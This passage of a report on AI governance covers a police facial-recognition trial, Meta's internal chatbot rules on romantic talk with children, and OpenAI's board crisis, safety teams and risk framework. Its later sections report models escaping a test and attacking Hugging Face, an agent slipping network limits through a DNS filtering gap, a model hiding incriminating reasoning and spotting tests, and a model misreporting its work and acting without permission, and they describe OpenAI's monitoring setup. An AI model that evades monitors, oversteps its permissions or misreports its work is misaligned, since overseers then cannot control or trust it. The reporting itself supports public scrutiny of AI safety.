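In 2019 the board had warned that society could not rely on companies to regulate themselves entirely, and had asked governments to legislate. Alberta, the province that includes Edmonton, had a law requiring police to submit a privacy assessment. Its privacy commissioner received the assessment on the day of the announcement, and the cameras went into use the next day. The commissioner's office said the police had not obtained approval, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The police replied that the law required them to submit the document but not to wait for a response, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Like Axon's board in 2022, the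 commissioner received notice too late to give an opinion before the project went ahead.

In April 2026 CBC News reported, based on internal documents, that the matching software came from an Israeli company, Corsight AI, and that a "critical fault" had stopped it from working for a week. It also reported that the police had asked to extend the test by three weeks, but it is unclear whether they got permission. Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026) quotes Kate Robertson, who studies police technology at the University of Toronto, calling the project probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada.

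The commissioner was still reviewing the project that month, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). The civilian commission that oversees the police had examined the plan in September 2025 and raised no objections. Its chair expected the police to report on the results before taking the project further.

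## Meta: chatbot rules that passed internal review

Axon announced a Taser drone even though its ethics board had voted against it. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, internal reviewers approved rules that let the company's chatbots hold romantic conversations with children.

The rules were part of a confidential document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Jeff Horwitz revealed them on 14 August 2025 in the Reuters article *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*.

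### What the standards allowed

The standards, which ran to more than 200 pages, defined which answers Meta's employees and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. They covered Meta AI, a general assistant, and the other chatbots on Meta's platforms. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the standards.

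The rule that caused the most anger allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In the examples, a chatbot admired children's looks in romantic language, and one of the children was eight years old. The standards did bar chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes another passage that barred them from describing sexual actions to a child during role play.

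Many of the other rules also allowed something bad while banning something worse. The standards banned hate speech but allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could invent a story that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted disease, as long as it added that the story was untrue. It could draw a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not attacking her with it.

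Some entries were very cautious. If a user asked for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, the standards suggested instead producing a picture of her holding an enormous fish. The writers had evidently thought hard about protecting an adult celebrity from sexual images, which makes it less likely that they wrote the rule on children without ever considering such harms.

### Meta's explanation

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, told Horwitz that these passages were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to provide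 the new version.

The rule came with several examples that fitted it, and the separate limit for children under 13 suggests that somebody had considered where to draw the line, though a mistake is possible in a document of this length. Meta also had a warning in April 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages. Twenty-eight Republican state attorneys general then demanded an explanation, according to *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire*, a newsletter from the campaign group Tech Oversight. The passages were still in the standards when Reuters asked about them months later.

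Meta's chatbots also did things that its rules prohibited, so correcting the document would not have been enough. *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that in internal tests, disclosed at a 2026 trial in New Mexico, the chatbots failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation nearly 70% of the time. Companies often design such tests to provoke failures, so the rate in ordinary conversations may have been much lower. Even so, the tests gave Meta evidence that its chatbots did not reliably follow its written rules.

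The public could not see the rules or the test results. In *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, Willison finds it understandable that Meta kept the standards confidential, but calls such documents some of the best available guides to how a chatbot is likely to behave. Outsiders could have objected to the rule on children much earlier if Meta had published it.

### What the safety staff had said in 2024

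Some Meta employees objected to romantic chatbots before the company released its AI companions in early 2024. Their messages became public in January 2026, when New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, filed them in a lawsuit against Meta. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) carries Reuters' account of the messages.

One dispute was about whether to let adults create romantic companions that were supposed to be under 18. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that the safety staff should push to block it, because "it sexualizes minors".

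Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, seems to have agreed with them on this point. According to a message from February, he thought adults should not be able to have romantic conversations with under-age characters, and companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But according to the summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of "choice and non-censorship".

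In March, two employees discussed work on romantic chatbots that would be open to users under 18. One wrote that they had "pushed hard" for parental controls to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the approach was unwise. He feared that sexual conversations might become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for?"

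Torrez argued that the messages showed Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejecting reasonable protections. Stone accused him of cherry-picking and pointed out that even the selected documents showed Zuckerberg asking for limits on explicit chatbots. The evidence is limited because Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, so his views come from other people's reports, and because a plaintiff chose which documents to quote.

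In Meta's favor, Zuckerberg apparently did want limits on explicit sexual content for younger users. But those limits still allowed romantic conversations that were not explicit, and Meta's staff were building chatbots for that purpose. The parental control is more damaging to Meta's case, because it would have let families decide for themselves without restricting anyone else. If the employees' account is right, Zuckerberg overruled the safety staff on it.

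### How reviewers could approve such a rule

Nobody has published an account of how the reviewers discussed the standards, so any explanation of why they approved them is partly guesswork. But the document and the messages suggest several reasons.

The reviewers were deciding what to tolerate; according to the document, an acceptable answer was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". When reviewers look for the limit of what a chatbot may do, an answer can seem moderate because the next example is much worse. A romantic compliment to a child may have looked cautious beside a sexual description of one. Reviewers who asked what an adult should say to a child would have been unlikely to approve either.

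Meta may have brought this approach from its social networks, where it has long decided which users' posts to remove. A company that hosts billions of posts has some reason to leave up things it dislikes. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, told Horwitz that the law was unsettled, but that letting a user post troubling material differs morally and technically from producing it. When Meta's own chatbot flirts with a child, the company cannot say it is only tolerating someone else's speech.

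The company's goals probably mattered too. Reviewers who knew that their chief executive wanted fewer restrictions would have had to defend prohibitions more than permissive rules. Both the rule on children and the position that the February messages attribute to Zuckerberg put the limit at explicit sexual content. However, the messages concerned teenagers, not eight-year-olds, and the published documents do not show that anyone wrote the rule to carry out his wishes.

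Approval by several departments may have made the review weaker than it looked. A lawyer could check whether a rule was legal, an engineer whether the company could train a chatbot to follow it, and a policy specialist whether it fitted Meta's other policies. All three could approve the same page while assuming that someone else had considered whether it was morally right. The chief ethicist was most obviously responsible for that question, but may not have read every example in more than 200 pages. Sinha and Davis had already objected to a related product, but it is not known whether either saw the final text.

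The result resembles the last of the five ways around a safeguard, in which reviewers approve what the rule was meant to stop. But there is no sign that anyone at Meta hid the examples from them. The reviewers may have shared the product team's idea of what was acceptable, in which case a right of veto would have made no difference.

### Two ethics teams broken up

By the time Meta's employees were arguing about romantic chatbots, the company had broken up two teams whose job was to look for such problems.

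Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product teams find possible harms early. It had around two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts. In September 2022 Meta disbanded it, according to Fortune (2022). The company said it remained committed to the team's aims and would give most members other roles, but it did not guarantee all of them a job.

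Meta formed a separate Responsible AI team in 2019. According to Startup Daily, the team was meant to find problems with Meta's approach to AI, such as insufficiently diverse training data. Meta laid off some of its members in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* (Kaur, 2023) reports that Meta reassigned the rest that November. Most went to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its main products, and that they would continue to work on preventing harm.

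Microsoft gave a similar reason for shrinking its Ethics and Society team. Most of Meta's team moved into the generative AI group about four months before that group's leaders reportedly refused the parental control. Anyone in the group who wanted to support the safety staff would have had to disagree with their own bosses.

These changes alone are not enough to explain the chatbot rules. The Responsible AI team had worked on problems such as biased data, and there is no evidence that it would have reviewed the standards if it had still existed. Meta still had safety staff who objected, and a chief ethicist who approved.

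### Automating the risk reviews

Three months before the standards became public, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate most of its reviews of new products and features. Software would soon handle up to 90% of all risk assessments, according to internal documents cited in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025).

Under the old system, human assessors had to approve a feature before it could reach billions of users. They asked, for example, whether it might violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread false information. Under the new system, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and the requirements the feature must meet. The team itself then confirms that the feature meets the requirements and launches it. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but in most cases the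 product team decides whether to request a human review.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automating decisions about AI safety and risks to young people. In an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said NPR had mischaracterised the system. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He explained that people wrote the rules in advance, the software applied them, and any issue the rules did not cover went to a human.

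Sherman also confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, and said the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. The two accounts therefore differ more on what to call the system than on how it works. If Sherman is right, the software makes no difficult judgements, but product teams still get an answer without anyone looking at their particular project.

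There are good arguments for some automation. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that it could reduce duplicated work, though she wanted humans to check the systems. But Meta's product teams have more freedom than Microsoft's to decide that their own projects are routine. Microsoft's teams must report sensitive uses to a separate office. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers were not privacy experts and that the company did not mainly judge them on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

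The privacy group EPIC has linked the automation plan to the chatbot rules, arguing that AI cannot make up for flawed policies. There is no evidence that the standards went through the automated system, and the people who approved them did no better than software might have. But the case points to a weakness in Sherman's defence. If people write a bad rule, software will apply it to every product, and people will have fewer chances to notice the mistake.

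Legal requirements have kept some of the reviews in place. Meta has had to review products for privacy since a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland was to keep making decisions about products and data in the European Union, which regulates online platforms more strictly.

### Inquiries and two trials in New Mexico

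After the Reuters report, Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Zuckerberg to complain that Meta had changed the rules only because of the publicity. Markey had already written to him about chatbots in September 2023. The FTC opened a broader inquiry, demanding information from seven companies about the effects of chatbots on children and teenagers, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Meta added new rules for teenagers' conversations, and in January 2026 it removed their access to AI companions until it had built a new version.

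The New Mexico lawsuit went further. Torrez's office had sued Meta in 2023, before the companions existed, mainly over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. The case was tried before a jury from February to March 2026 and before a judge in May, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million, as PPC Land explains.

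On 6 August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community, and ordered it to pay another $567 million. According to KSL NewsRadio, he also told Meta to prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a child.

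Meta had claimed a year earlier that its own policies already prohibited sexualised role play with minors. The order overlaps with much of those policies, but Meta cannot drop it or quietly write an exception into a 200-page manual. However, PBS News reported that the new protections would apply only to children in New Mexico, that Meta had no deadline for introducing them, and that the company planned to appeal.

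### A national settlement that leaves out chatbots

Later that month, Meta agreed to a much larger settlement with 51 attorneys general. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* puts its value at up to $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). EPIC points out that Meta has to pay about 30% of the settlement money only if TikTok and YouTube adopt matching rules. The agreement still needed court approval when the states announced it.

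The settlement covers Instagram and Facebook, not chatbots, so it did not penalize Meta for its chatbot rules. The California Attorney General said the case was about features of the two platforms that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, and about Meta misleading the public over the risks. The terms include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and hidden like counts.

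It does change who checks Meta's work on the features it covers. An independent auditor will examine the company's compliance for five years and set or approve the measures used to judge it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that the auditor's access and independence are uncertain, and that the public will see only summaries without confidential material. Still, no outside auditor had to approve the Content Risk Standards or test whether the chatbots followed them.

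Torrez regretted that the national deal lacked New Mexico's "direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). He still called the deal historic, and had already begun drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to chatbots. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said on the day of the settlement that AI chatbots "pose a comparable concern" to social media (Whitford and Miller, 2026, *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*).

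## OpenAI: the board, the safety teams and the risk framework

Meta's safety staff objected to romantic chatbots, but the chief executive made the final decision. OpenAI's founders tried to prevent this by giving a nonprofit board control of the company, including the power to dismiss its chief executive.

### The board's power and the five days in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Training large models soon cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could raise money from investors.

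OpenAI capped investors' profits, at 100 times their stake for the earliest investors, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, not to shareholders. Only a minority of the directors could hold shares. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

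On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. It had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four, among them Helen Toner and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said without giving examples that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and nobody could formally overturn their decision. But by Monday Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at $86 billion and might have collapsed without Altman.

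The threat left the directors little bargaining power. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the board would have controlled a nearly empty company while its former employees built the same technology for an employer with no such mission. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

Toner later said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, however, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust had led to Altman's removal, not concern about product safety or the pace of development, according to OpenAI's summary. The firm found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal.

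These accounts are compatible, since directors cannot supervise safety if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them about it, even if no particular model worries them. The board also weakened its own position by refusing to explain itself, which left employees to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation without details.

### What the restructuring kept

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and leave the nonprofit with shares in it. Former employees objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, had some influence over the outcome. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

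OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The restructuring also removed the caps on profit.

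The foundation still appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, so it formally keeps the power that the board used to dismiss Altman in 2023. However, most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the corporation's board, so using that power would mean acting against a board they belong to. The staff and investors who got Altman's dismissal reversed also have far more money at stake now.

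The two attorneys general obtained some protection for safety. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can order the company to halt a release. Kolter sits on the foundation's board but not the corporation's. Because OpenAI made these commitments to state officials, they are harder to drop than an ordinary company policy.

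### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI created the Superalignment team. Its task was to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The words "to date" limited the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's computers. If OpenAI had secured 100 million hours of chip time by then, for example, the team could expect 20 million hours over the four years, or 5 million a year if spread evenly, however much more the company bought later. It was still a large promise, because safety researchers rarely get that much.

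In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, from about half a dozen sources, that the team had never come close to receiving its 20%. Managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources also said that OpenAI had never explained to the team how it would calculate the share or when the team would get it. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team estimated its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute.

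That estimate does not prove that OpenAI broke the promise by a factor of ten or more, because it describes a share of everything the company had at the time, whereas the promise concerned a fixed amount. OpenAI could have planned to deliver most of that amount in later years, but the team lasted only ten months. The promise was also too vague to give Leike and Sutskever a schedule they could cite when a manager refused a request.

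In December 2023 the team published an experiment in which GPT-2, a small, old model, supervised the much more capable GPT-4. This stood in for people supervising a machine smarter than they are. GPT-4 often did much better than GPT-2, though not as well as it could have with correct answers to learn from.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Within days OpenAI dissolved the team, a change it described as integrating the work more deeply into its research. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

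Leike's public complaint is specific and supports the anonymous accounts, though Leike or close colleagues may have been among the sources. Outsiders would not normally hear that a team had been refused chips, so this is a less visible way to weaken a team than closing it.

### Three more teams

Miles Brundage led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for very powerful AI. He left in October 2024, writing that neither the world nor any leading laboratory, including OpenAI, was ready. He wanted to publish more freely than OpenAI allowed. The company dissolved the team and reassigned its members.

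A month earlier OpenAI had created a Mission Alignment team of about half a dozen people, led by Joshua Achiam, to help employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026, made Achiam its "chief futurist", and called this routine reorganisation. OpenAI lost both teams' advice when it closed them, but neither team had the power to hold back a model.

OpenAI set up the Preparedness team in 2023 to test whether models could help cause catastrophes and to design ways to contain the danger. Its leadership was unstable. The first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other work in July 2024, and in December 2025 OpenAI was advertising for a new head at $555,000 a year plus shares.

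On 17 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic model risks at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to a summary of the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it offered shares to the public.

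OpenAI rejected this account the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

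OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that the company has divided the safety work by subject, but they disagree about whether the people doing it still form a team. OpenAI's description is fair if the subject leaders meet regularly and Jain can compare their findings, but the Financial Times' description is closer if each leader mostly works with colleagues outside safety. OpenAI said in its statement that they have a common boss, which doesn't establish how the group works.

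The dispute came during wider staff changes. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the departing head of safety. The head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left in August, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*.

### How the Preparedness Framework works

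The Preparedness team applied OpenAI's safety framework, which the company first published in December 2023 and rewrote in April 2025. Under the first version, OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or lower.

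The 2025 version keeps only the two upper levels. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, for example, a High model could give a novice real help in making a known weapon, while a Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new weapon. The other two areas the framework now covers are cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and deals with it through other policies.

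OpenAI staff first test a model and report on what it can do. If it reaches a capability threshold, they also report on the safeguards that should contain the danger. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees, examines both reports and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and the board's safety committee can review their decision. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

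OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group's members and can reject its advice or decide without it, so the group cannot veto a release or delay one by failing to reach a conclusion. The framework therefore depends on Altman and a few colleagues, unless the board's committee intervenes.

Under another clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and make sure that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promises to remain more protective than the rival.

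A reasonable argument for this clause is that a company protects few people by withholding dangerous help that anyone can already get from another company's model. But if OpenAI relaxed its rules, a rival with a similar clause could cite that as a reason to relax its own, and each step might look small. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met its conditions.

The framework required safety tests but did not guarantee enough time for them. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a May launch date. One person said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful.

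In July 2025 Altman also postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, asking for more time to test "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark saying that such a model "can't be deprecated", meaning the company could not withdraw it later. OpenAI released it a few weeks later, in August.

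### August 2026: the first Critical model

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the framework's Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach that level. The model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

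OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited access to networks. It also began to monitor Astra's actions and written reasoning wherever the model worked as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. Li (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*, calls it one of the first times an AI developer has publicly held back a model over security.

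The rules may have required OpenAI to do more. In 2025 it had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had. In August 2026 it paused only part of the work while it set the new requirements. This is defensible, because OpenAI had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical and needed to run the model to find out. But a company that writes a safety standard while its model is on hold has a strong reason to choose one it can meet soon.

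A second slowdown had a different cause. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run while it did smaller ones and checked how the models behaved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made in the meantime:

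- Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
- The system aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of picking up worrying activity.
- If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should stop the activity.

The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their outputs. OpenAI now requires it whenever models at or above a certain capability level are trained or evaluated with tools. Earlier monitoring covered only the "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that escaped was not being monitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

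Constantin also describes OpenAI as rewriting the framework because it no longer fits. OpenAI wrote, more mildly, that it would "evolve" the document and needed an approach that went beyond it. Either way, OpenAI is changing the framework just as it begins to matter. The changes announced so far add requirements, so they do not look like an attempt to avoid it.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. In a set of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its usual safeguards off, Sol tried this in 56% of cases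 and Astra in none. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) records the launch on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, argued that OpenAI's report on the model was worrying because Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, could alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and was remarkably good at recognising tests.

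This weakens the finding of no attempted attacks, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. It also affects one of the main safeguards, since some of the monitors read the model's reasoning. The framework had slowed the model and produced real protections. But the same company set the standard, ran most of the tests, and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

Outsiders had trouble judging the pauses too. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business report, quotes online sceptics who called them marketing or feared that laboratories would use safety to excuse disappointing training runs. Altman said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later ones. The sceptics had no direct evidence, and OpenAI had commercial reasons not to pause training. Its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion had disappointed some investors,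 while Anthropic had reported more than $11.5 billion.

Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. OpenAI could have used the clause on competitors to argue for looser requirements because a rival was pressing ahead, but it did not invoke the clause in any of its three statements about Astra. In September Altman instead discussed asking rival laboratories to join a voluntary pause, as Siddiqui (2026) describes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

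### September 2026: another pause and a withheld model

On 20 September, soon after the new monitoring began, an agent that was supposed to be searching for information got around the limits on its internet access. It used a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, to reach a public chatbot. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, an alarm went off within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

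On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, along with their use of tools inside the company. ChatGPT continued as normal. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, but said it would start a new training run rather than resume the affected one. It was the second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The agents had also accessed government websites without authorisation, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, and the company promised to end the pause only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

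Three days later OpenAI announced that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Jain said in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) that it had become worse in two respects. It was more deceptive, sometimes misreporting what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

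OpenAI confirmed that it had chosen not to release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Beaumont called the decision a delay, while Zeff called it a cancellation. OpenAI planned to work instead on the safety of later, more capable models.

This is the best evidence that OpenAI's safety staff can change a decision. Researchers found the problems in internal tests, and the company gave up a finished product that was due within weeks. The timing favored OpenAI in two ways, though that doesn't explain away the test results. The company lost less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI still had a new leading model to sell. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when a cautious decision was good publicity.

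The framework deserves little direct credit. Its thresholds cover dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement, but not dishonesty about completed work or exceeding a user's permission. OpenAI applied a separate standard for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what people intend. By September it had a process that could block a model that failed an alignment evaluation even from internal use, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI can adapt a standard that exists mainly in internal practice to problems nobody foresaw, but outsiders would find it hard to notice if the company weakened it.

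### A separate team or people inside other teams

When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, it argued, much as Microsoft and Meta had when breaking up their own teams, that safety work is more effective close to the people who build the product.

The events of 2026 lend it some support. Safer training required engineers to rebuild test environments, restrict network access, and change how models earned rewards. A separate safety team could have recommended these changes, but the people who ran the training would have had to make them. Superalignment was a separate team with its own leaders and a public promise of resources, but it still struggled to get chips.

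But dividing the work by subject also carries a risk. Constantin argued that no single team at OpenAI now "holds the whole picture". If a model falls just short of the thresholds for cyberattacks and self-improvement, two specialists might each pass it, even though the two abilities together may be more dangerous than either result suggests. Jain could catch this if the specialists report their doubts as well as final scores.

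Putting one executive in charge of research and safety has a similar trade-off. That person can stop a training run without persuading another department. But they are also responsible if research falls behind, and may settle the conflict between safety and progress privately, before the advisory group or the board hears of it.

OpenAI's arrangement in August was not fully embedded, because by the company's account the subject leaders all reported to the head of safety rather than to the managers of particular products. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra under this arrangement, about two months after the reported breakup of the Preparedness team. So stopping a release evidently did not require a separate team, at least when the head of safety objected and senior leaders agreed.

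But they agreed at an unusually favourable time. Ethics staff at other companies told researchers that they had more influence during a crisis, and OpenAI had just been through a summer of public crises. The Superalignment team asked for chips in a quieter period, when the company could refuse without public consequences.

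## OpenAI: staff warnings, outside investigators and dismissals

The public learned that OpenAI had turned down the Superalignment team's requests for chips from people close to the team, who spoke to reporters. Self-regulation depends on such people because, when a company writes its own safety rules and checks its own compliance, its employees may be the only ones who know that it has broken a rule. Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

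### Shares in exchange for silence

OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years. Employees would normally keep vested shares after leaving. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and barred them from revealing that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose all their vested shares, which might be worth millions of dollars.

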